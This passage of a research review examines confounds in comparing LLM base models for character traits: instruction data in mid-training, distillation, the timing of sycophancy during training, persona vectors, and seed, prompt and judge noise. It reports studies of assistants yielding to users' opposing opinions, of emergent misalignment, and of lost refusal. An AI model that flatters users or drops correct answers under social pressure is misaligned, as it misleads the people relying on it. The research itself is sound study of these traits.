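Matching validation loss requires a common unit, because loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Bits per byte avoids this problem, but equal loss may still not mean equal learning. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss went with better judged quality among runs of the same model and method, but this did not hold between families. On some tasks, untrained Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of the same size but were judged worse. A small base may also need repeated passes over the data to reach the loss of a large one. After about two passes, judged quality stopped improving and the models became worse at following general instructions.

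A subtler bias can arise when models are compared at the same training loss. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at several learning rates and found that, among checkpoints with the same training loss, those from higher rates had lost more general ability and their internal representations had moved further from the base model's. Suppose that doubling the learning rate doubles the movement per step but reduces the loss only 1.5 times as fast. The run then needs two-thirds as many steps to reach the same loss, so it moves a third further in total. If one base needs a higher learning rate than another, matching their losses can leave the first with less of its original behaviour.

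Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer some support for matching on loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and found no schedule that gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. This finding is compatible with the results of Rofin and colleagues, who varied the learning rate itself and measured general ability instead of misalignment. However, it comes from comparisons within one model at a time, so it provides little evidence about whether two different bases at equal loss have acquired the trained character to the same degree.

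Matching how far training moves each base has the opposite weakness to matching a result. If two bases start with different tendencies and training changes each by the same amount, much of the original gap will remain, partly because of the matching rule. Distance is also hard to define across different bases. Weights in networks of different shapes have no common scale, and even in networks of the same shape, the curvature formula implies that equal changes in weights can have unequal effects. The KL divergence between each assistant's responses and those of its starting checkpoint is easier to compare. But a base that already responds like an assistant needs to change less, and training it to the same divergence as the others could push it past the intended behaviour.

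A cross-base study can compare bases across many training settings instead of relying on a single rule to choose one setting for each. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned each base at many learning rates and plotted what it learned against what it forgot, because one checkpoint doesn't fully show how a base adapts. A study of character could plot sycophancy, for example, against task performance for every run. If base A is more sycophantic than base B at every level of task performance, the choice of tuning rule does not explain the difference. If the curves cross, which base appears more sycophantic depends on when the researchers stopped training.

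## Base models that have already seen instruction data

Two base models of the same size, trained with well-chosen settings, can still differ in how much instruction data their training included before post-training. One model's data may include millions of assistant-style answers, while the other's contains little besides web pages, books and code. Many developers now add instruction data before they release a base model, in different amounts and at different times, and most don't publish the details.

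### How instruction data gets into a base

The most direct route is to mix existing post-training datasets into mid-training, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Olmo 3.

Developers also turn ordinary documents into questions and answers. DatologyAI, a data-curation company, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, an open model described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of these came from rephrasing web text, including by converting pages into question-and-answer pairs.

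Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, went further and pretrained models from scratch on only instructions and answers. They made about 18 million templates by taking real queries from chat logs, forums, search engines and instruction datasets and replacing the specific details with blanks. They then matched web documents with suitable templates, and a small language model filled in the blanks and extracted an answer. At least 80% of each answer had to be text from the document. Another model graded the pairs, and the team kept those that scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for relevance and concision. With the same source documents and number of tokens, models trained on the pairs gave better free-form answers than models trained on the documents.

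A model pretrained on instruction data is still a base model in the usual sense, because nobody has post-trained it. But its data already reflect decisions normally made in post-training, such as what users ask and what counts as a good reply.

AI-written web pages can enter pretraining data without the developer choosing to include them. People have posted chatbot output online since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and web crawlers collect it. Ettinger and colleagues crawled scientific, educational and general websites for Olmo 3 between September 2024 and June 2025, so assistants probably wrote some of those pages. A base model's age is therefore also a confound. T5, one of the two bases that Itzhak and colleagues compared, dates from 2019 and cannot have learned anything from ChatGPT output.

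### The Olmo 3 mid-training mix

Olmo 3 is the best-documented case, because the developers published the composition of its 100 billion mid-training tokens:

| Type of data | Share of mid-training tokens |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 39.2% |
| Web pages and PDFs | 32.4% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Reasoning traces from other models | 8.3% |
| Flan | 5.0% |
| Tülu 3 SFT data | 1.1% |

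The last two rows are instruction datasets used for post-training. Other companies' assistants generated much of the rest. GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct generated questions about Wikipedia passages, and the reasoning traces came from models such as QwQ, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. A trait of the Olmo 3 base model could therefore come from another company's post-training.

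The Tülu share is small, but it amounts to 1.1 billion tokens in 1.45 million documents. The full Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million SFT examples, so the base model had already trained on roughly as much of this material as one full pass of Tülu SFT would provide. The overlap is partial because Ettinger and colleagues drew on an expanded pool of 1.95 million documents, which included examples that the Tülu developers had filtered out. If they sampled the pool evenly, the base model had seen about three-quarters of the examples in a Tülu recipe.

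The Olmo 3 team, however, removed the chat template and joined the messages with blank lines, because special chat tokens had caused problems in a test. Models trained on those tokens kept producing them in their answers, and the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring software could no longer read the answers. A template written in ordinary text lowered the score only to 46. The Olmo 3 base was therefore exposed to much of the content of the Tülu conversations but not to their markers, and a researcher who tested it only with chat markers could underestimate that exposure.

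The team had good reason to include the instruction data and reasoning traces, which raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7 in 100-billion-token runs. They also gave models trained on candidate mixes a quick round of SFT and checked the resulting assistants, so they chose the final mix partly for how well it responded to their own kind of post-training. A cross-base study that uses a similar post-training recipe would give Olmo 3 an advantage over bases whose developers had prepared them for a different kind of post-training.

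### Training on the same examples again

Suppose a researcher applies a Tülu recipe to Olmo 3 and to a base model that has never seen the data. SFT raises the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If Olmo 3 gives a token in a Tülu answer a probability of 0.6 and the other model gives it 0.3, the first increase is proportional to 0.4 for Olmo 3 and 0.7 for the other model. Olmo 3 will change less during SFT because part of the change happened before SFT.

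A study that measures how far each model moves during post-training would then find Olmo 3 resistant to the recipe. One that measures only the finished assistants might find that Olmo 3 had taken on more of the recipe's character, because it had trained on the recipe's data twice. Both studies could attribute their results to pretraining. They would be right in the sense that Olmo 3 first saw the data then, but the cause would be the recipe's own data.

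It's hard to predict how strong this effect would be. Ettinger and colleagues found that benchmark questions in the mid-training data raised scores on some benchmarks, such as the reading test DROP, but not others. The data contained all of GSM8K, yet the model scored higher on GSM8K after the team removed the leaked questions. The developers of Marin, another open model, saw the same thing and attributed it to a mismatch between the formats of the leaked questions and the test. Tülu conversations joined by blank lines might likewise carry over only partly to SFT in a chat template.

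If a base model's training data are open, a researcher can check which of the post-training recipe's examples appear in them and drop those from the recipe. The usual method looks for matching runs of words, but *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) points out that this misses reworded copies. If the data are closed, even this check is impossible. The Tülu data have been public since 2024, so any later base model may have been trained on them.

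### What the Qwen, Gemma and Llama developers disclose

Cross-base studies most often use Qwen, Gemma and Llama. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) confirms that Qwen3 base models saw instructions in pretraining, which covered 36 trillion tokens in three stages. Alibaba's Qwen team used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens in formats that included textbooks, questions and answers, and instructions. The second stage, of about 5 trillion tokens, had a higher proportion of synthetic data. The team doesn't give the amount of instruction data or name the datasets. Instruction data in Qwen3's pretraining is consistent with Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that the Qwen2.5 bases they tested answered questions without any template.

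Google used another route for the smaller Gemma 2 models. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), they learned by distillation, in which a student model copies the probabilities that a larger teacher assigns to every possible next token. The student minimises

−Σₓ P_teacher(x | context) · log P_student(x | context).

Ordinary pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the word that actually comes next, whereas distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for all possible next words. If a web page continues with "freedom" but the teacher gives "love" a probability of 0.3, the student learns to give "love" about 0.3 too. The student can therefore pick up the teacher's preferences from text that people wrote. If the teacher was trained on instruction data, these can include some effects of that data, even if the student never trains on any. Christian and colleagues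 found that the pretrained Gemma 2 2B favours words about relationships, and this preference could have come from its teacher as well as from its own corpus.

The Qwen team also distilled its smaller models, but during post-training, so that step affects the Qwen3 assistants and not the bases.

In a training-data summary for Gemma 4, Google (2026) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". That rules out inherited weights but doesn't by itself rule out training on text or probabilities from earlier models.

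One study measured dozens of pretraining checkpoints for some model families but had only the finished base models for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, so nobody outside Meta can see when a Llama base model acquired a habit. Ettinger and colleagues describe a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where the leading open studies all used models whose pretraining or mid-training data was undisclosed. If the mid-training data included the test questions, rewards unrelated to the correct answer can appear to work as well as rewards based on it.

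### When sycophancy appears during training

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Haonan Huang and Chengkun Cai, October 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on when a character trait appears. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, which are training paths from a base model to a released model.

Each of their 240 main test items is a short first-person account. In one, the narrator admits to baking peanuts into a friend's cookies because the friend has a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether the act was wrong or acceptable, and the researchers write the assistant's first answer themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark about looking at the question again. The model gives a second verdict, and the researchers read off the probability that it has flipped. Their main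 measure is

S = average over both first answers of [flip rate after the opposing opinion − flip rate after the neutral remark].

The subtraction matters because models also abandon answers for no reason. A score of 0 means the user's opinion doesn't change the flip rate, and 0.5 means it raises the rate by 50 percentage points.

Olmo 3 7B scored 0.24 at the end of its first pretraining stage and 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training. Mid-training took 47,684 steps, so the rise happened within its first 4%, or about 4 billion tokens. If the data were evenly mixed, those tokens included only about 46 million from Tülu and 210 million from Flan.

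By step 2,000, the opposing opinion flipped the answer 95% of the time with one wording and 87% with another. Together with the scores, this implies that the flip rate under pressure rose from about 70% to 91%, while the rate after the neutral remark fell from 46% to about 32%. About two-fifths of the increase in the score therefore came from the model keeping its answer more often when nobody objected. When the user gave an opinion in the first message, before the assistant had answered, the model's tendency to follow it hardly changed. Mid-training seems to have changed how the model handles a conversation in which it has already taken a position, rather than created its tendency to agree with users.

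The timing suggests that the instruction data caused the change, but mathematics, code and reasoning traces entered training at the same time. Huang and Cai therefore say they can locate the change but not isolate its cause. They also saw the rise only with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because the early checkpoints failed a comprehension check when prompted in the chat template. Applying the same test to mid-training runs with and without instruction data, like the pair Ettinger and colleagues trained, would come much closer to identifying the cause.

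Apertus, an open Swiss model, had instruction-style sources in its pretraining mix, yet its 8-billion-parameter version stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining. It scored 0.10 as a base model and 0.27 after SFT. Some exposure to instructions is evidently not enough to produce the jump, though the amount, format and timing may matter. K2-Horizon 3.7B was already yielding at its first measured checkpoint and showed no trend over the next 52. This may be because much of its pretraining data was synthetic text, but nobody has tested this.

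Across 29 lineages, the score typically changed by 0.11 in either direction between the base and the released model. The base models of Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 8B score 0.54 and 0.10, a much larger difference. If the same post-training recipe moved each score by a typical amount, a large gap would remain, and a researcher who didn't know about the mid-training would attribute it to the web corpora.

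### Which questions a model gives way on

Two models with the same average score can give in to pressure on different questions. Huang and Cai therefore recorded how far each model moved under pressure on each of the 240 items, and tested whether an earlier checkpoint's item-by-item results predict the released model's.

Some items are easy to flip with or without pressure, which would make any two checkpoints look alike. To allow for this, they first predicted the released model's record from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then added the earlier checkpoint's own record under pressure and measured how much of the remaining error disappeared on items left out of the fitting:

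I = 1 − (squared error with the pressure record) / (squared error without it).

A value of 0 means the pressure record adds nothing, and 1 means perfect prediction. These results are for opposing opinions. The sibling is another assistant from the same base model.

| Released model | Base | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
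| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The DPO column is the least surprising, because only a final round of reinforcement learning separates those checkpoints from the released models. The low values for bases and siblings are more informative. On the peanut story, for example, the opposing opinion raised the flip rate from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, an assistant that another developer built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own assistant from the same base.

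Five versions of Olmo 3 7B skipped SFT and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Across all 13 pressure lines, the base model's results predicted those of the version trained on mathematics very well (0.94) and those of the version trained on instruction following much less well (0.33). In the chat template, these values fell to 0.76 and 0.05. So the base model's pattern persists best when post-training is narrow and unrelated to the behavior being measured, and even then the result depends on the prompt format.

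### Why bias profiles can still follow the base

Itzhak and colleagues found that cognitive biases depend more on the base model than on the instruction data. Much of the apparent conflict with these results comes from differences in what the studies measured.

Before estimating the base model's contribution, Huang and Cai removed whatever its ordinary answers could predict. For Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, the answers that pretraining checkpoints gave without pressure sometimes explained 30% to 45% of the released model's pattern. The low values in the table describe only the remainder. This correction is sensible for studying how models respond to pressure, but a researcher measuring pretraining's share would want to count the part it removes.

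The effect in the bias study was also small. Sharing a base brought two models only about 11% closer together, so they could still disagree on many individual questions. Itzhak and colleagues used SFT with LoRA on two general datasets, while most of the models in the sycophancy study went through full-scale SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 versions without SFT suggest that lighter or narrower post-training preserves more of the base.

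A base model may also contain information that its behaviour doesn't reveal. When Huang and Cai added the base's internal activations to the prediction, the error fell by a further 7% for the Olmo 3 7B assistants and by 17% to 18% for the 32B ones. Activations from unrelated models also reduced the error, by up to 3% to 11%, so only some of the improvement can be specific to the base. The uncertainty ranges also overlap.

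### Trait directions that form before mid-training

If mid-training can raise sycophancy so quickly, one might suspect that it is where assistant traits come from. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, give a reason to doubt this. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. To find one in a base model, they described a character called Alex who either has the trait or has its opposite, and asked the model to continue the text. A judge kept the continuations that were coherent and showed the intended behaviour. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets:

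v = (average with the trait) − (average with its opposite).

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes should then make the trait stronger.

One study tested vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining (about 13 billion tokens), long before mid-training. Evil was close to its full strength by about 12 billion tokens, but humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. In Apertus 8B, the vectors existed at the earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

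The direction was recognisable early in pretraining but kept changing. The early vectors' cosine similarity to the vector at the end of pretraining started at about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions would score close to 0.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. The claim about pretraining is too strong for a study of character, because a model can be able to write an evil or flattering character without being evil or flattering by default. The same vectors appeared in Olmo 3 and Apertus, whose base models differ greatly in how often they yield to users. Having the vectors therefore cannot explain that difference. It must depend on when and how strongly each model uses them, and a cross-base comparison measures that strength.

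Their post-training results are compatible with the sycophancy study. SFT weakened only impoliteness. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors dropped at the DPO stage, which is also when much of the item-by-item pattern of sycophancy forms in several models.

### Instruction-tuned checkpoints used as bases

Three of the studies described earlier started from instruct releases. This is a more serious problem than instruction data in mid-training, because these models have usually also had preference training or reinforcement learning, with rewards that differ between companies.

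Suppose two identical base models are each equally likely to flatter or be candid. Company A's post-training triples the odds of flattery, and company B's leaves them unchanged. A researcher then applies a shared recipe that divides the odds by four. A's model now flatters 43% of the time and B's 20%. This 23-point gap comes entirely from company A's post-training, not from pretraining.

Assistants trained from the same base model differ in how much they yield to an opposing opinion. On Huang and Cai's second test, which uses factual claims, the Llama 3.1 8B base scored 0.06 for yielding, while three assistants trained from it scored 0.12 (Tülu 3), 0.22 (Meta's assistant) and 0.25 (Hermes 3). A study that starts from Meta's assistant begins with a model that scores more than three times as high as its base.

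*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), which studies the effect of post-training on models whose training data included leaked test questions, calls for checkpoints without intermediate fine-tuning for this reason. Sometimes no such checkpoint is available. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba has not released the base of Qwen3-32B. Labels can also be misleading. DeepSeek built the 8-billion-parameter version of its R1-Distill Llama on a true base but the 70-billion-parameter version on Meta's Llama 3.3 assistant, so comparing the two sizes would also compare two kinds of starting checkpoint.

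Even a true base model only partly meets the requirement. It has had no separate fine-tuning stage, but it may have been trained on the same instruction examples during mid-training.

### Does mid-training belong to pretraining's share?

Researchers classify mid-training in different ways. Ettinger and colleagues count it as part of training the base model, and the Qwen team calls its equivalent the second stage of pretraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* treats it as a separate stage. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) continues training a finished base model, Qwen3-14B, on synthetic documents and presents this as a way to study pretraining interventions.

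How we define pretraining can change the result. The Olmo 3 7B base scores 0.44 higher than the Apertus 8B base on yielding to an opposing opinion. If we instead use the Olmo 3 checkpoint from the end of its first stage, before the instruction data, the gap is only 0.14. More than two-thirds of the difference therefore counts as an effect of pretraining only if pretraining includes the later stages. The finding that sycophancy usually precedes post-training is ambiguous in the same way, because Huang and Cai count mid-training checkpoints as pretraining.

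There are practical reasons to count mid-training as part of the base model. Someone who chooses a base for a product cannot remove the last 100 billion tokens of its training. The training stage is also a matter of record, whereas sorting data by type requires judgement. For example, FineInstructions answers are mostly text that people wrote, but the questions and the selection of passages imitate an assistant's work, so the dataset could reasonably be classed as ordinary text or as instruction data.

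The argument against attributing traits learned from instruction data to pretraining is that most readers take pretraining to mean learning from books and web pages. It would be odd to reclassify a trait from a product of post-training to a product of pretraining because a developer used part of the SFT data a few weeks earlier.

The better solution is to count mid-training as part of pretraining's share but report its contribution separately. This is possible for Olmo 3 because its developers released the intermediate checkpoints. A researcher can apply the same post-training recipe to the checkpoint from before mid-training and to the finished base model, then see how much of the character difference appears only with the finished base. The earlier checkpoint has weaker skills, so this comparison needs the same comprehension checks as a comparison between model sizes. The earlier checkpoint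 will also have been trained on some AI-written web pages, and choosing a different checkpoint can't avoid this.

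## Variation between training runs and between measurements

Even if two bases match in size, format, training settings and exposure to instruction data, the finished assistants will differ somewhat. Training one base twice with the same recipe would produce two slightly different assistants, and testing either assistant twice would give slightly different scores. A gap between bases is informative only if it is larger than the gaps between repeated training runs of the same base and repeated tests of the same assistant.

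### Four sources of noise

| Source | What varies | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Initial weights and order of the text | More pretraining runs on the same corpus |
| Post-training run | Order of the examples and, with LoRA, initial values of the added matrices | More post-training runs from the same base |
| Sampled responses | The answer a model happens to give to a prompt | More responses to each prompt |
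| Choices in the test | Items, wording, answer order and judge | More items, wordings, orders and judges |

Suppose a study has P pretraining runs per base, R post-training runs from each of those, N test items and K responses to each item, and that every assistant answers the same items. If we ignore interactions between the sources, the standard error (SE) of the gap between two bases is given by

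SE² ≈ 2 · [s²_pre / P + s²_post / (P·R) + s²_resp / (P·R·N·K)] + s²_item / N.

The s values are standard deviations between pretraining runs, between post-training runs, between responses to the same item, and between items in the size of the gap. The number of questions, N, appears only in the last two terms. With one training run per base, the first two terms stay at 2 · (s²_pre + s²_post) however many questions are asked. More questions give a more precise measurement of two particular assistants, including any accidents of their training. The formula omits wording and judge because most studies use only one of each, so their effects never average out.

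*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes finding this problem in its own research. The team had been comparing fine-tuning recipes by their scores on a 1,000-item benchmark, where the usual error bar is ±3.4 percentage points. When the team reran one recipe with different seeds, the variation between runs was roughly twice that. The team concluded that it had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to resolve.

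### Repeated pretraining runs

Pretraining is so expensive that developers rarely repeat it, so most of the evidence on variation between runs comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia family of open models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly similar across seeds, but a few runs were outliers.

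*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten 410-million-parameter models for social stereotypes using CrowS-Pairs, the stereotype test from the tokenizer experiments, and a similar test called StereoSet. The overall scores had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.84 percentage points across seeds. Scores for single categories varied more. On CrowS-Pairs, the highest and lowest seeds were 3.94 points apart overall but 19.44 points apart on stereotypes about physical appearance. Some of that spread may reflect the size of the category, since a score based on few sentence pairs changes a lot when the preferred sentence differs in only a handful of them.

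Yahia and colleagues also scored 25 models with a billion parameters, each trained once on a different data recipe. In one series of five, they mixed two corpora in different proportions. The StereoSet score was 60.97% with only the first corpus, 61.92% with only the second, and 63.49% with a quarter of the first and three-quarters of the second. They interpret this as a non-monotonic effect of mixing, but if seed noise in these models resembles that in the smaller models, the peak could easily be chance. Two runs on identical data would then typically differ by about 1.2 points, and the highest and lowest scores among five runs would often differ by twice that.

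Noise can also change the sign of a small effect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences improves later pretraining. Across three seeds at 3 billion parameters, the gain in average benchmark score was stable, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a team that ran only one seed could have reported that the warm-up harms grammar or that it helps.

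Some methods estimate this noise with less compute. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) started from a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% of the way through pretraining and ran the last tenth three times on separate samples of data. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for the average score and up to 0.9 for single tasks. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much scores fluctuate between the last few checkpoints of one run. Both methods probably underestimate the full variation, because the models they compare share most of their training and so also share the random effects of that training.

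All of these numbers are for base models. It is still unknown how much two pretraining runs on the same corpus would differ in character after the same post-training, so s_pre in the formula has no good estimate.

### Repeated post-training runs

The evidence on post-training seeds is better, because Itzhak and colleagues trained each of their four combinations of base model and instruction data three times. The standard deviation of bias scores between seeds, averaged over the 32 biases and four combinations, was about 0.10. Bias scores varied somewhat more across seeds than scores on 17 subject groups of MMLU, perhaps partly because bias scores run from −1 to 1 and accuracy from 0 to 1.

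That average hides large differences between biases:

| Score | Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| Status-quo bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| MMLU accuracy | OLMo on Tulu-2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| In-group bias | T5 on Flan | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | T5 on Flan | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
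| MMLU accuracy | T5 on Flan | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The three OLMo runs have similar MMLU scores but differ in negativity bias, the tendency to give more weight to bad news than to good. One run strongly reverses the bias, while the other two show little bias in either direction. A stable benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a training recipe produces a stable character.

Itzhak and colleagues argue that averaging over seeds recovers the underlying pattern. They cite the correlations with the developers' own models mentioned earlier, 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, which they call strong. But correlations of that size account for only about a quarter of the variation in the original scores for OLMo and a third for T5. Noise is one reason, because each original model is a single run, and the switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA is another, but the experiment cannot separate their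 effects.

The team also set a threshold of 0.088 for treating a bias score as different from zero, calculated from the sampling error of 1,000 test items per bias. This threshold doesn't account for variation between seeds, which is larger. With a seed standard deviation of 0.10, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 0.088 about half the time.

Other traits vary much less between seeds. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran SFT and DPO with three seeds on copies of a model that differed only in the last data they saw in pretraining. They measured how much less ready each copy became to refuse harmful requests during DPO. Averaged over three benchmarks, the standard deviation across seeds for the two main copies was under one percentage point. This suggests that researchers should measure seed noise separately for each trait, since a figure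 for cognitive biases would greatly overstate the noise in refusal. But they pretrained each copy only once, so their seeds cover variation from post-training and evaluation, not from pretraining.

### How large a gap three runs can detect

Take two bases with three post-training runs each, a trait score between 0 and 1, and a seed standard deviation of 0.10, about the average in the bias experiment. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

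SE = √(0.10² / 3 + 0.10² / 3) ≈ 0.08.

With only six runs, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, so a two-sided t-test at the 5% level requires a difference of 2.78 standard errors instead of the familiar 1.96. The gap must therefore reach about 0.23. More runs help in two ways, by lowering the standard error and by making the estimate of the noise more reliable:

| Runs per base | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed at the 5% level |
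|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.09 |

A study with three runs per base would miss a true gap of 0.23 about half the time, because chance would push the measured gap below the threshold.

The error from test items is smaller and easier to reduce. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on capability tests and found, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of the gap between two models on the same N questions is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is one model's success rate. For 200 yes-or-no items and a rate near 50%, that is 0.035. A team that considered only this error would call any gap above 0.07 significant, but the threshold based on variation between training runs is more than three times as large. Using 20,000 items instead of 200 would reduce the item error to 0.0035, but would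 reduce the combined standard error only from about 0.09 to 0.08.

The framing effect, the clearest difference between OLMo and T5 in the bias experiment, passes this kind of test. The gap between the bases was 0.39 on Tulu-2 and 0.36 on Flan, or 3.4 and 3.0 standard errors based on the spread of the actual runs. Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 32 biases, though finding the gap on both datasets makes chance a less likely explanation. Without any correction, 32 tests at the 5% level would produce one or two "significant" differences even if the bases were identical.

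Passing the test shows that these two checkpoints lead to different assistants, but not that their corpora do, because the twelve models in that experiment came from only two pretraining runs, one for OLMo and one for T5. If separate pretraining runs on the same corpus varied with a standard deviation of only 0.05 (an invented figure), the standard error for a claim about corpora would be 0.11 instead of 0.08, and adding post-training runs could not bring it below 0.07.

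### Repeated answers and reworded questions

Some noise remains after training is over. Wang divides it into prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, and data noise, which comes from having drawn these questions and not others:

total variance = variance between questions of the average score + average variance within a question.

Asking each question many times reduces only prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same question. Asking more questions also reduces data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Giving both models the same questions helps too, because hard questions then lower both scores and much of the data noise cancels out. On a coding test with 164 problems, unpaired scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different. With shared questions and averaged answers, 2 to 4 points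 is enough. Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in Wang's comparisons. If that also holds for character, repeating questions would be an easy way to improve most cross-base studies.

A model's answers to personality questionnaires also depend on features of the test that should not matter. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave 25 open models two standard questionnaires with the questions in 250 different orders. They set the temperature to 0, so each model always chose its most likely answer and the order was the main thing that varied. Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Letting models reason before answering usually increased the variation, as did paraphrasing the questions for models above 50 billion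 parameters. These standard deviations are for answers to individual questions. A trait score averages about nine answers, so it should be more stable unless the answers shift together.

Models also differ in how much their scores vary when a test is repeated. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) gave several models the same test 100 times each. The variance in agreeableness was 1.68 for DeepSeek and 9.28 for Llama 3.1 8B. If a comparison tested each of these two models once, most of the uncertainty in the result would come from Llama.

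Small changes in format can have large effects on models' answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review, cites worst cases in which changes such as new option labels made models switch answers more than 70% of the time in one experiment and shifted the rate of a single moral category by up to 164% in another. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests, reports significant effects of wording for almost all models and traits, but notes that TRAIT, a questionnaire designed for language models, is less sensitive to wording and option order.

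Two other results are more encouraging. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, tests models with the response options in both the original and reverse order. For closed-form answers, scores under the two orders correlated at 0.93, and the average score moved by only 0.03. For open-ended answers, the correlation was 0.73. In *Stable Personas* (2026), differences between conversations under identical conditions made up only about 7% of the variance in scores. However, the researchers had told the models to play personas of low, moderate and high intensity, whose average self-reported scores were 1, 19 and 29 on a 36-point scale. With differences that large, noise will be a small share of the variance. Two assistants with the same post-training probably differ much less, so the same amount of noise would make up a much larger share.

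### Judges and scoring rules

When a language model grades the answers, the grading adds noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that 44.7% of the variance in a judge's scores comes from the judge scoring the same item differently on repeated calls. Averaging five independent calls would cut that share to about 14%.

Calling a judge repeatedly doesn't remove its consistent biases. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), the judge's general strictness or leniency accounted for over 94% of the variance in benchmark scores at the default setting. But in a cross-base study, if the same judge scores both bases and is equally strict with each, its strictness cancels out of the difference between their scores.

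The judge's more specific preferences do not cancel. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts on a range of qualities. On average, 34.4% of the variation came from the texts, 33.4% from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32.2% from the remainder, which includes disagreement about particular texts as well as random error. A judge that scores Qwen's phrasing higher than Llama's would contribute to the remainder. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that collecting more items never removes error from the choice of judge. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that agreement between repeated runs of one judge with one prompt supports conclusions only about that judge and prompt.

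Lu and colleagues' sycophancy results depended on the scoring rule. In an appendix, they tested their six copies with questions about language-technology research, philosophy and politics. They scored agreement with the user in three ways: by the log-probability of the agreeing answer in plain text, by its log-probability inside the chat template, and by the answer the model wrote in a chat. A copy could rank among the more sycophantic under one rule and among the less sycophantic under another. Tests of persona and values on the same copies showed no consistent direction either.

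The copies may have been almost equally sycophantic, so that noise alone could reorder them. Or the three rules may measure different tendencies, since a model can assign high probability to an agreeing answer as text without giving that answer as an assistant. The probe doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Lu and colleagues treat both sets of results as null and limit their claims to refusal, which they had checked with two detectors, a list of phrases such as "I cannot" and a trained classifier. The difference in lost refusal between the two copies they compared was 9.3 points under the first detector and 8.2 under the second. If they had scored sycophancy with only one rule, they would not have seen that the ranking depended on the rule.

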